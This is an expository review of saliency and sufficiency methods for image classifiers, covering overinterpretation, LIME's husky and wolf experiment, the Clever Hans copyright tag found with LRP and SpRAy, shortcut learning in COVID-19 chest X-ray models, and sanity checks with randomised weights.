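
Researchers can cover an object to see how a classifier does without it, or test how much of a picture they can cover before the classifier changes its answer. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same answer. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied it to photographs and found that networks confidently classify sets of pixels that people can't recognise. On ImageNet, these pixels are often near the border.

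### Sufficient input subsets

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the classifier's confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$ while a mask hides all the others:

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the confidence in the predicted class $c$, and $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ set to the average colour of the dataset. There are far too many subsets to check them all, so Carter and colleagues use a procedure called backward selection:

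1. Start with the whole picture.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the confidence. Then permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, noting the order.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

The search continues to the last pixel because the confidence can fall below the threshold and recover later. Every pixel in the result is needed to keep the confidence above the threshold, but a different search might find a smaller set.

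Masking the first subset and searching again finds further subsets that don't overlap with it. This distinguishes the two toy networks to which integrated gradients and Shapley values gave identical scores. The network that needs both regions has one subset containing both, while the network for which either region is enough has two subsets of one region each. On small photographs, however, the 2020 study collected only one subset per picture.

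Backward selection is too slow for large photographs. The network Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and a single search would need about 4 billion runs. Carter and colleagues therefore introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. Let $M_i$ be 0 if pixel $i$ is visible and 1 if it is masked, so that the network receives $z=x(1-M)$. One backward pass estimates the effect of masking each pixel:

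$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i}=-\sum_{\text{colour}}x_{i,\text{colour}}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,\text{colour}}}$$

The method masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient and repeats this for about 900 rounds. The gradient-based estimate can be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and masking is a large change. But the method checks the final subset by running the network on it, so the subset is sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

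### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For three CNNs, the average subset that kept 99 percent confidence covered 2.2 to 2.5 percent of the picture, or about 25 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5 percent of pixels to survive backward selection in every training and test picture, and set the rest to zero. The table gives test accuracy:

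| Network | Whole pictures | Trained on whole pictures, tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks trained on whole pictures did almost as well on the chosen pixels, and were slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such pictures classified 19.2 percent correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0 percent with 30 percent of the pixels and 68.2 percent with half of them.

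On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average 9 percent of a picture's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. The average varied by class, from 1.1 percent for "bearskin" to 40.0 percent for "English foxhound". In a sample of 1,000 pictures, these pixels clustered along the borders, although ImageNet objects are mostly near the centre. In a picture of a pizza, they lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table around it, and in one of a traffic light, they lay in the sky. A new Inception v3, trained and tested on selected subsets of 10 percent of the pixels, reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for the original network on whole pictures.

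Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They conclude that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds and that the pixels are real statistical signals in the benchmarks. Their main argument for the second claim is that new networks trained only on the pixel subsets can classify subsets of unseen images.

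### Real signals or the first network's verdict?

A trained network also chose the pixels in the test pictures, after processing each whole picture. Backward selection tends to keep pixels that favour that network's answer and drop those that favour other classes. A new network could therefore do well by learning to read the first network's answer from the pixels that are left. If so, accuracy should depend mainly on which network chose the pixels, and much less on which network is trained on them. Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this:

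| Network that chose the 5% | Its accuracy on whole pictures | ResNet20 trained on the subsets | ResNet18 trained on the subsets | VGG16 trained on the subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The clearest case is ResNet20, which scores 92.5 percent on whole pictures but 94.9 percent on pixel subsets chosen by the more accurate ResNet18. Deleting pixels adds no information about the picture, so the improvement must come from ResNet18's choice of which pixels to keep.

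This is an example of the class information leakage that Rong and colleagues described for masks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a model trained to select features can encode the class in the position of a single selected feature, if there are at least as many features as classes.

Backward selection can leak by leaving out contrary evidence, even though it isn't trained to send a code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". If an explanation drops "denies", a patient with a 55 percent chance of readmission might seem to have an 80 percent chance.

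As a precaution against leakage, Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the predicted class instead of the true one, so the selection doesn't use the correct label of a misclassified picture. Jethani and colleagues prove that a subset chosen this way can't, on average, predict the true label better than the whole picture does, but that it can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. The selected pixels can therefore still leak the first network's prediction, which is right at least 92 percent of the time on CIFAR-10.

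Random subsets avoid the problem, because their positions don't depend on the picture. Networks trained on them reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even 5 percent of the pixels carry a good deal of real information. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10 percent of pixels reached 64.5 percent top-1 accuracy, only 7 points less than with chosen pixels, and its top-5 accuracy was higher, at 85.4 percent against 83.7. We would expect this if selection keeps evidence for one class and discards evidence for the runners-up, though ResNet-50 did better with chosen pixels on both measures.

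A random tenth of the pixels is spread over the whole photograph, including the object, so the 64.5 percent is no evidence that border pixels are informative. It does show that most of the 71.4 percent could be reached without specially chosen pixels. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the pixels' colours and how much from the positions the first network chose. One way to find out would be to train a network on images that keep the chosen positions but give all the chosen pixels the same colour.

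### Subsets rarely transfer

One ResNet18 classified the pixel subsets it had chosen with 94.8 percent accuracy. On the same subsets, other networks trained on whole pictures scored much lower, with 25.8 percent for a second ResNet18, 29.2 percent for ResNet20 and 27.5 percent for VGG16. Carter and colleagues found that other architectures could classify the chosen subsets and interpret this as a sign that the subsets aren't specific to one model, but they had trained those architectures on the subsets.

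They explain this by saying that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label, and each network learns to use different ones. The subsets could also be fitted to quirks of a single trained network. Both may be true, since all three scores are well above chance. The volunteers' 19.2 percent also looks less poor beside these scores, because the gap between people and networks is large mainly when a network classifies pixels chosen for it.

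### Unusual inputs and the choice of search

A photograph with 95 percent of its pixels in one flat colour is unlike anything in the training data. Networks trained on whole pictures scored no better than chance on CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to a random 5 percent of their pixels. Backward selection tries about half a million masked versions of each picture, so it may find rare ones that happen to produce a confident answer. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network, because the pixels they keep are unmodified, but they did alter the other 95 percent.

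They address the worry about unusual inputs with the training experiment, which the leakage problem weakens, and with calibration, which rescales the logits so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. After calibration, the average subset for the two ResNets grew only from about 2.5 percent of the picture to 2.9 and 3.5 percent. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2 to 8.3 percent, but only 23 pictures still reached 99 percent confidence. However, calibration on ordinary pictures doesn't ensure sensible confidence on masked ones.

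Better evidence links the subsets to how the networks handle ordinary pictures. Misclassified pictures had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures, and lower confidence would normally make the subsets larger. Small subsets could therefore be a warning sign of errors, whatever the pixels contain.

The location of the pixels is less certain, because it depends on the search. With the original search, ResNet20's pixels on CIFAR-10 gathered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues found that this happened because removing any of several pixels often had the same effect, and the program always broke such ties in the same way. When they added tiny random noise to break the ties, the pixels moved towards the centre. But the gradient version of the search chose pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10. Only this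 version was fast enough for ImageNet, so the search may be partly responsible for the border pattern there.

They reply that the network predicts the class from every subset with the required confidence, so each heatmap accurately shows sufficient pixels, and that both searches find subsets people can't interpret. This supports the claim that such subsets exist, but not the stronger claim that the network relies on the border when it classifies the whole picture. Sufficient pixels need not be necessary, and the pizza itself might also have been enough for the classification.

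### When a faithful explanation looks like nonsense

A faithful map can look wrong when a classifier relies on the background, and it will look like nonsense if the classifier relies on pixels that mean nothing to people. Carter and colleagues warn that a method tuned to produce sensible-looking maps could mislead users in these cases, for example by highlighting the pizza when the network used the plate. This warning holds however rare such networks are. But a nonsensical map isn't necessarily faithful, since a poor method can produce one too.

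### SEAMS and compact masks on the object

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced a method called SEAMS that also looks for sufficient pixels but usually finds compact regions on the object. It gives every pixel a mask value between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep), and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The replaced pixels become a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the picture and a distorted copy that has been rotated, swirled and recoloured. The method minimises

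$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert g(\mathcal A(\tilde x))-g(x)\rVert^2\big]+\lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the confidence in one class, and $\tilde x$ is the picture after replacement. $\mathcal A$ is a random crop, rotation, blur or change of colour, and $\alpha$ is a budget for how much of the picture to keep. The first term grows if the output moves in either direction, so the method has no incentive to make the network more confident than it was. The second term, with $\lambda=2$, favours small masks.

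On ten pictures, the masks that preserved the confidence in a class kept an average of 1.0 to 1.7 percent of the image, depending on the network. With the rest of the image blurred, average confidence was 0.85 to 0.96. These masks are smaller than Carter and colleagues' subsets on ImageNet, but the sizes aren't comparable because the fills differ, and blur keeps some of the scene. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blur with grey, average confidence across the ten pictures fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and for one picture of a spaniel it fell from 0.93 to 0.34. They therefore describe the masks as sufficient only together with the fill.

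The design of SEAMS probably helps to put the masks on the object. The random crops can be as narrow as half the picture's width, so they often cut off the border, and blurring weakens isolated pixels. A scattered subset at the border would rarely survive these changes. This makes SEAMS useful for finding evidence that is robust as well as sufficient, but poorly suited to finding the fragile subsets Carter and colleagues reported.

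SEAMS masks also transfer better between networks. In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pixels and filled in the rest with a method from Rong and colleagues that estimates missing pixels from their neighbours. Masks made for a small vision transformer gave an average confidence of 58.8 percent on that network and 53.6 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN. But keeping randomly scattered pixels instead still gave 43.9 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, because this method can reconstruct much of a picture from pixels spread evenly across it. The masks for the two networks overlapped little, even though repeated runs on the same network gave similar masks.

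A SEAMS mask can also leave out things that matter. In pictures with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, it tends to cover only one or a few, because those are enough to classify the image.

### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, start from an existing saliency map and ask how much of it a user must keep to preserve the prediction. For each picture in a calibration set, they find the highest threshold $\sigma_i$ at which the pixels scoring at least $\sigma_i$ still produce the original class. They then choose a common threshold $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that is no higher than $\sigma_i$ for at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of those pictures. In a new picture, the explanation consists of all pixels whose score $\phi_j$ reaches it:

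$$S=\{j:\phi_j\ge\sigma_\varepsilon\}$$

They prove that, for pictures drawn independently from the same source, the chance of leaving out a pixel needed for the prediction is at most $\varepsilon$. The results sometimes fell short of this in tests on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, with scores from FastSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values. At the 95 percent level, the selected pixels covered 37 percent of the picture but preserved only 85 percent of predictions. When they selected groups of similar neighbouring pixels and put the scores on a common scale, the selected pixels covered 34 percent of the picture and preserved 96.5 percent of predictions.

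One likely reason for the shortfall is that the proof assumes a prediction preserved at a high threshold is also preserved at every lower one. Lowering the threshold adds pixels, which can be evidence for another class. Carter and colleagues had already found in 2018 that confidence can fall and recover as the set of pixels changes.

The explanations are much larger than 9 percent because Alkhatib and Lowry don't search for the smallest subset. They use one threshold for all pictures and must follow the saliency map's ranking. With a poor map, the explanation can cover nearly the whole picture. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, even FastSHAP's explanations covered at least 90 percent.

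### Do the newer methods contradict the border finding?

The three methods measure different things. Carter and colleagues show that some small subset of pixels near the border can be enough to classify an image, while SEAMS finds a small region on the object that is enough when blurred surroundings remain. Both findings can hold for the same network and image. Conformal explainers measure how much of a particular saliency map is needed, and whether that map gives more weight to the object or the background depends on the attribution method.

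SEAMS makes border subsets weaker evidence that a network relies on the border, because it shows that pixels on the object can often preserve the answer too. It doesn't rule out such reliance, since the blurred background may be contributing. For example, a network that still recognises a pizza from a compact mask on it might also recognise it from the plate. Contradicting the border finding directly would require showing, with the same network, pictures and fill, that no small border subset is enough.

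## Three shortcuts that explanations brought to light

When an explanation marks a strip of sky at the edge of a picture, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the network or in the search that produced the explanation. The best evidence that explanations can expose a shortcut comes from three better-known studies that avoid this problem, because their explanations pointed to things people could recognise and test: snow behind wolves, a copyright tag on photographs of horses, and markings on chest X-rays.

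There is also little dispute that these cues were shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from correlations that data collection creates, such as a photographer's tag that appears on only one class. The main cues in all three studies came from data collection, so they are hard to defend as legitimate context.

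### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any design. For a single picture, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of segments greyed out. Describe each copy by a list $z'$ with a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every hidden one.
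3. Run the classifier on each copy $z$ and record its confidence $f(z)$ in the class of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the more the copy resembles the original picture $x$.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the confidence from the list of visible segments.

The last step chooses the segment scores $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

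where $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of segments, such as ten, and fits scores only for those. A segment with a high positive score tends to raise the confidence when it is visible.

Unlike occlusion, LIME hides many segments at once, so each score reflects a segment's effect in many combinations. But its linear model can't represent cases where two segments matter only together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the original picture. They also point out that segments can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone is everywhere.

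"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on text classifiers that used at most ten words for each prediction, so the words each classifier relied on were known. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words on average. The paper included no comparable test on images.

### The husky and the wolf

For their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Inception, a CNN. The classifier labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow, or just a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

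The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

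| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, and Ribeiro and colleagues add that the students were much more certain the second time. But some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice. The two errors were already a strong clue, and no group took a second look without explanations. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered their trust in that too. (Later user studies used planted artefacts, which "Tests with planted artefacts" describes.)

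The experiment therefore shows that explanations can help people notice a shortcut that is simple, strong and visible. It doesn't test whether LIME's explanations are accurate, because we know about the snow from the choice of training pictures and from the 60 further photographs. A highlighted patch of snow also doesn't show whether the classifier recognises snow or responds to any light area near the bottom of the picture. Darkening the snow or putting the animal on a white floor would distinguish these possibilities.

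Ribeiro and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, this time in a text classifier. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the "Atheism" class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. When online workers used the explanations to choose words to delete, the retrained classifiers did better on those pages. This is stronger evidence for LIME than the husky experiment, because changing the classifier confirmed the explanations.

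### Does a hidden patch of snow still look like snow?

In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) question the conclusion about the snow. They describe LIME as filling each hidden segment with its own average colour. The average colour of snow is off-white, so a picture with its snow "hidden" still appears to contain snow.

The effect on LIME's scores is easy to work out. Ignoring the weights, the score of a snow segment is roughly

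$$w_{\text{snow}}\approx \text{average of }\big[f(\text{snow visible})-f(\text{snow filled in})\big]$$

If the classifier responds to the fill as it does to snow, replacing snow with the fill barely changes its output, however much it depends on snow. This problem would therefore make LIME miss the snow, and it can't easily explain why LIME would highlight it. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe the hidden segments as greyed out, which would remove the brightness. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs provides evidence of the shortcut without relying on LIME.

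Sokol and Flach illustrate the problem with a husky picture that Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 percent confidence. When they used average colours to cover everything except the segment LIME had scored highest, the confidence was still 77 percent. With black instead, it fell to 9 percent, and "Siberian husky" came first with 59 percent. Average colours therefore leave a lot of information in the picture. The drop with black is less dramatic than it looks, because the two breeds are very similar and together still had 68 percent. The test also used an ordinary pretrained network, not the biased classifier, so it provides no direct evidence about the original experiment.

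The objection matters more to someone looking for an unknown shortcut. Snow, sky and calm water are common background cues, and they are fairly uniform, so filling them with their average colour barely changes them. If a LIME explanation made this way leaves the sky unmarked, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the sky. Other fills have their own biases, and Jain and colleagues showed that LIME's explanations depend heavily on the choice of fill.

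### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, a shortcut turned up in a benchmark that researchers had used for years. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object:

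- **A Fisher vector classifier.** This older design has no deep network. It summarises the local edge patterns in the whole picture and in seven parts of it, and a linear classifier scores the summary.
- **A CNN.** This network learned from ImageNet first and then from PASCAL VOC photographs.

The two models were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the CNN.

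To explain the predictions, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it, in proportion to how much each one contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. In this basic form, the pixel scores add up to the output, so LRP divides the output among the pixels and doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes.

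The CNN's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, which had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures, and apparently nobody had noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The meadow may have helped, so the tag might not have the same effect on every picture. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a much larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, but the tag had little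 effect on the CNN.

The heatmap made the discovery possible, because few people would think to test a tag they had never noticed. It shows how LRP's rules divide the score, but that alone doesn't establish what would happen if the tag were gone. The edits settled whether the classifier depended on the tag.

In the same study, both models also seemed to find horses more easily in photographs with show-jumping hurdles. The heatmaps highlighted the hurdles for the Fisher vector classifier, but the horse and the rider's knees for the CNN. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the CNN doesn't use the hurdles, and that these photographs are easy for it because they show the horse from the front in mid-jump. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the hurdles, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the LRP heatmaps.

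### Finding odd heatmaps among thousands

An unusual heatmap is useful only if someone looks at it. Ribeiro and colleagues had a method for choosing a representative set of explanations for text, where the same word occurs in many documents. They left images for later, because a segment in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare heatmaps by position instead, in a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

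1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix $W$, with $w_{ij}=1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L=D-W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each heatmap.
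5. Use the eigenvalues to decide how many groups there are, sort the heatmaps into them, and show the groups to a person.

The eigenvalues reveal the groups because $L$ has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every group with no links to the rest. If a few links join the groups, these eigenvalues are slightly above zero, and a sudden jump to larger values marks where the distinct groups end. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.)

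SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. Heatmaps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The CNN's heatmaps formed a single connected group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, which suggests that clustering them without heatmaps would not have exposed the tag.

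Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so their discovery about aeroplanes is better evidence that SpRAy works. In one small group of aeroplane photographs, the CNN's heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges. The CNN needs square input, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain bands of sky. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the pattern. An average measure would have missed it too, since the heatmaps for aeroplanes generally showed little weight on the background.

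To check whether the padding contributed to the "aeroplane" score, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the padded area in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score, random noise the most and plain sky blue only a little. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain colour raised the score. Noise might lower any score because it is so unusual, but that doesn't explain this increase. The effect was also larger for bands at the top and bottom than at the sides, as we would expect if the network had learned it from photographs of the sky. The edits confirm that the padding contributed to the score, though they note that the network didn't mainly depend on it.

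SpRAy probably works best for cues like these, which appear in the same place in many pictures. Snow or graffiti can appear anywhere, so heatmaps that highlight them may not look alike after shrinking. A shortcut that the model uses for every picture of a class might not form a separate group. If the heatmaps aren't faithful, clustering will group their errors too.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model and tested whether it had learned to recognise the disease.

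The researchers suspected the training data. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific publications and websites, of which 312 showed patients with COVID-19. The negative ones were 112,120 images from a single hospital in the United States. Any systematic difference between the two collections would predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, explains in a 2021 article by the Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, that a model can then succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from, without learning anything about the disease.

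The researchers also built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences. They trained a CNN called DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on both. The table shows the AUC for telling positive X-rays from negative ones:

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
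| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the models trained on publications and the US hospital lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset, and those trained on the Valencia data lost about 60 percent. Using hospitals from one region, as the Valencia data did, didn't solve the problem. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning in medical imaging isn't limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

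DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to picking up spurious details, did not close the gap. The label could also have meant different things, because X-rays in publications probably show clear signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19.

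All this was evidence of a shortcut before anyone had looked at a saliency map. Physics World also reports that the researchers saw the drop first and then looked for the specific shortcuts. The maps contributed by suggesting what those shortcuts were.

### From the maps to edited X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when people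 look at many.

The researchers tested the maps by replacing the 10 percent of pixels with the highest scores in each of 100 negative X-rays. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels, although the text and the figure caption differ on the direction of the change. The test shows that the maps are better than chance at finding influential pixels, which is a weak standard, but not that any particular marker matters.

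Swapping the markers does. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the model's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images:

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
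|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, they repeated each kind of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of the random patches lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did. Editing the image therefore does not by itself explain the marker's effect.

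The edits also show how much each cue matters, which is hard to tell from a saliency map. In the negative X-ray, changing the marker alone reduced the model's confidence from near certainty to 50 percent. In the positive one, the model remained almost 99 percent confident after the swap, so other features must have supported its answer. These figures come from individual X-rays and don't measure a marker's average effect.

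To look for cues that the maps might have missed, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so at least some of the changes affected features the classifiers use. The experiment doesn't show which changes those were, because the generative networks learn whatever distinguishes the collections.

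### Shortcuts that work in a second hospital

External data can reveal a shortcut without a saliency map, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that external tests aren't enough, because some shortcuts work in both the training data and the external data. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. These networks had an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on the external dataset. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test.

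From this and the drop in performance, they conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from recognising the disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure that share. A network's ability to detect a patient's sex doesn't show that the COVID-19 classifiers used sex to make predictions, and some of the drop could have occurred because the classifiers learned real signs of disease poorly from only a few hundred positive images. The evidence that they used the patient's position is stronger, because moving the shoulders changed the score and the difference in position occurs in both datasets.

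In this case, combining maps with edits can reveal a shortcut that external data might miss. If a second hospital had used the same markers in the same way, the models might have kept their high scores there, but swapping the markers would still have changed their answers. Saliency maps can help researchers decide which swaps to try. They are less useful for a cue such as the patient's sex, which may be spread across the whole X-ray, like the sepia tone that LIME can't assign to any segment.

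## Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Swapping a side marker or deleting a copyright tag can confirm what a saliency map suggests, but only when the map points to something people can recognise and edit. A more general check changes the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. Both compare a method's map for a properly trained network with its map for a network that has learned nothing useful about the classes. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

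### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer that outputs the logits and moving down until every layer is random, with a new map computed at each step. Another version randomises only one layer. The map should change because the gradient depends on the weights. For example, the gradient of $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$.

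The label test involves training a second network of the same design on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95 percent accuracy on the training pictures, but the networks did no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained with the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

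The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3 and on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test on the small networks only. They compared maps by eye and with four scores:

- **Rank correlation with signs.** This measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, from most negative to most positive.
- **Rank correlation without signs.** This uses only the size of each pixel's score.
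- **Structural similarity (SSIM).** This compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the maps patch by patch.
- **Histograms of gradients (HOG).** This compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

### Which methods passed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
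| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients fell in between. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation also stayed high when signs were ignored, but when they were included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A user who looks only at the shape of the highlighted area could therefore mistake the map of a partly randomised network for a sensible explanation.

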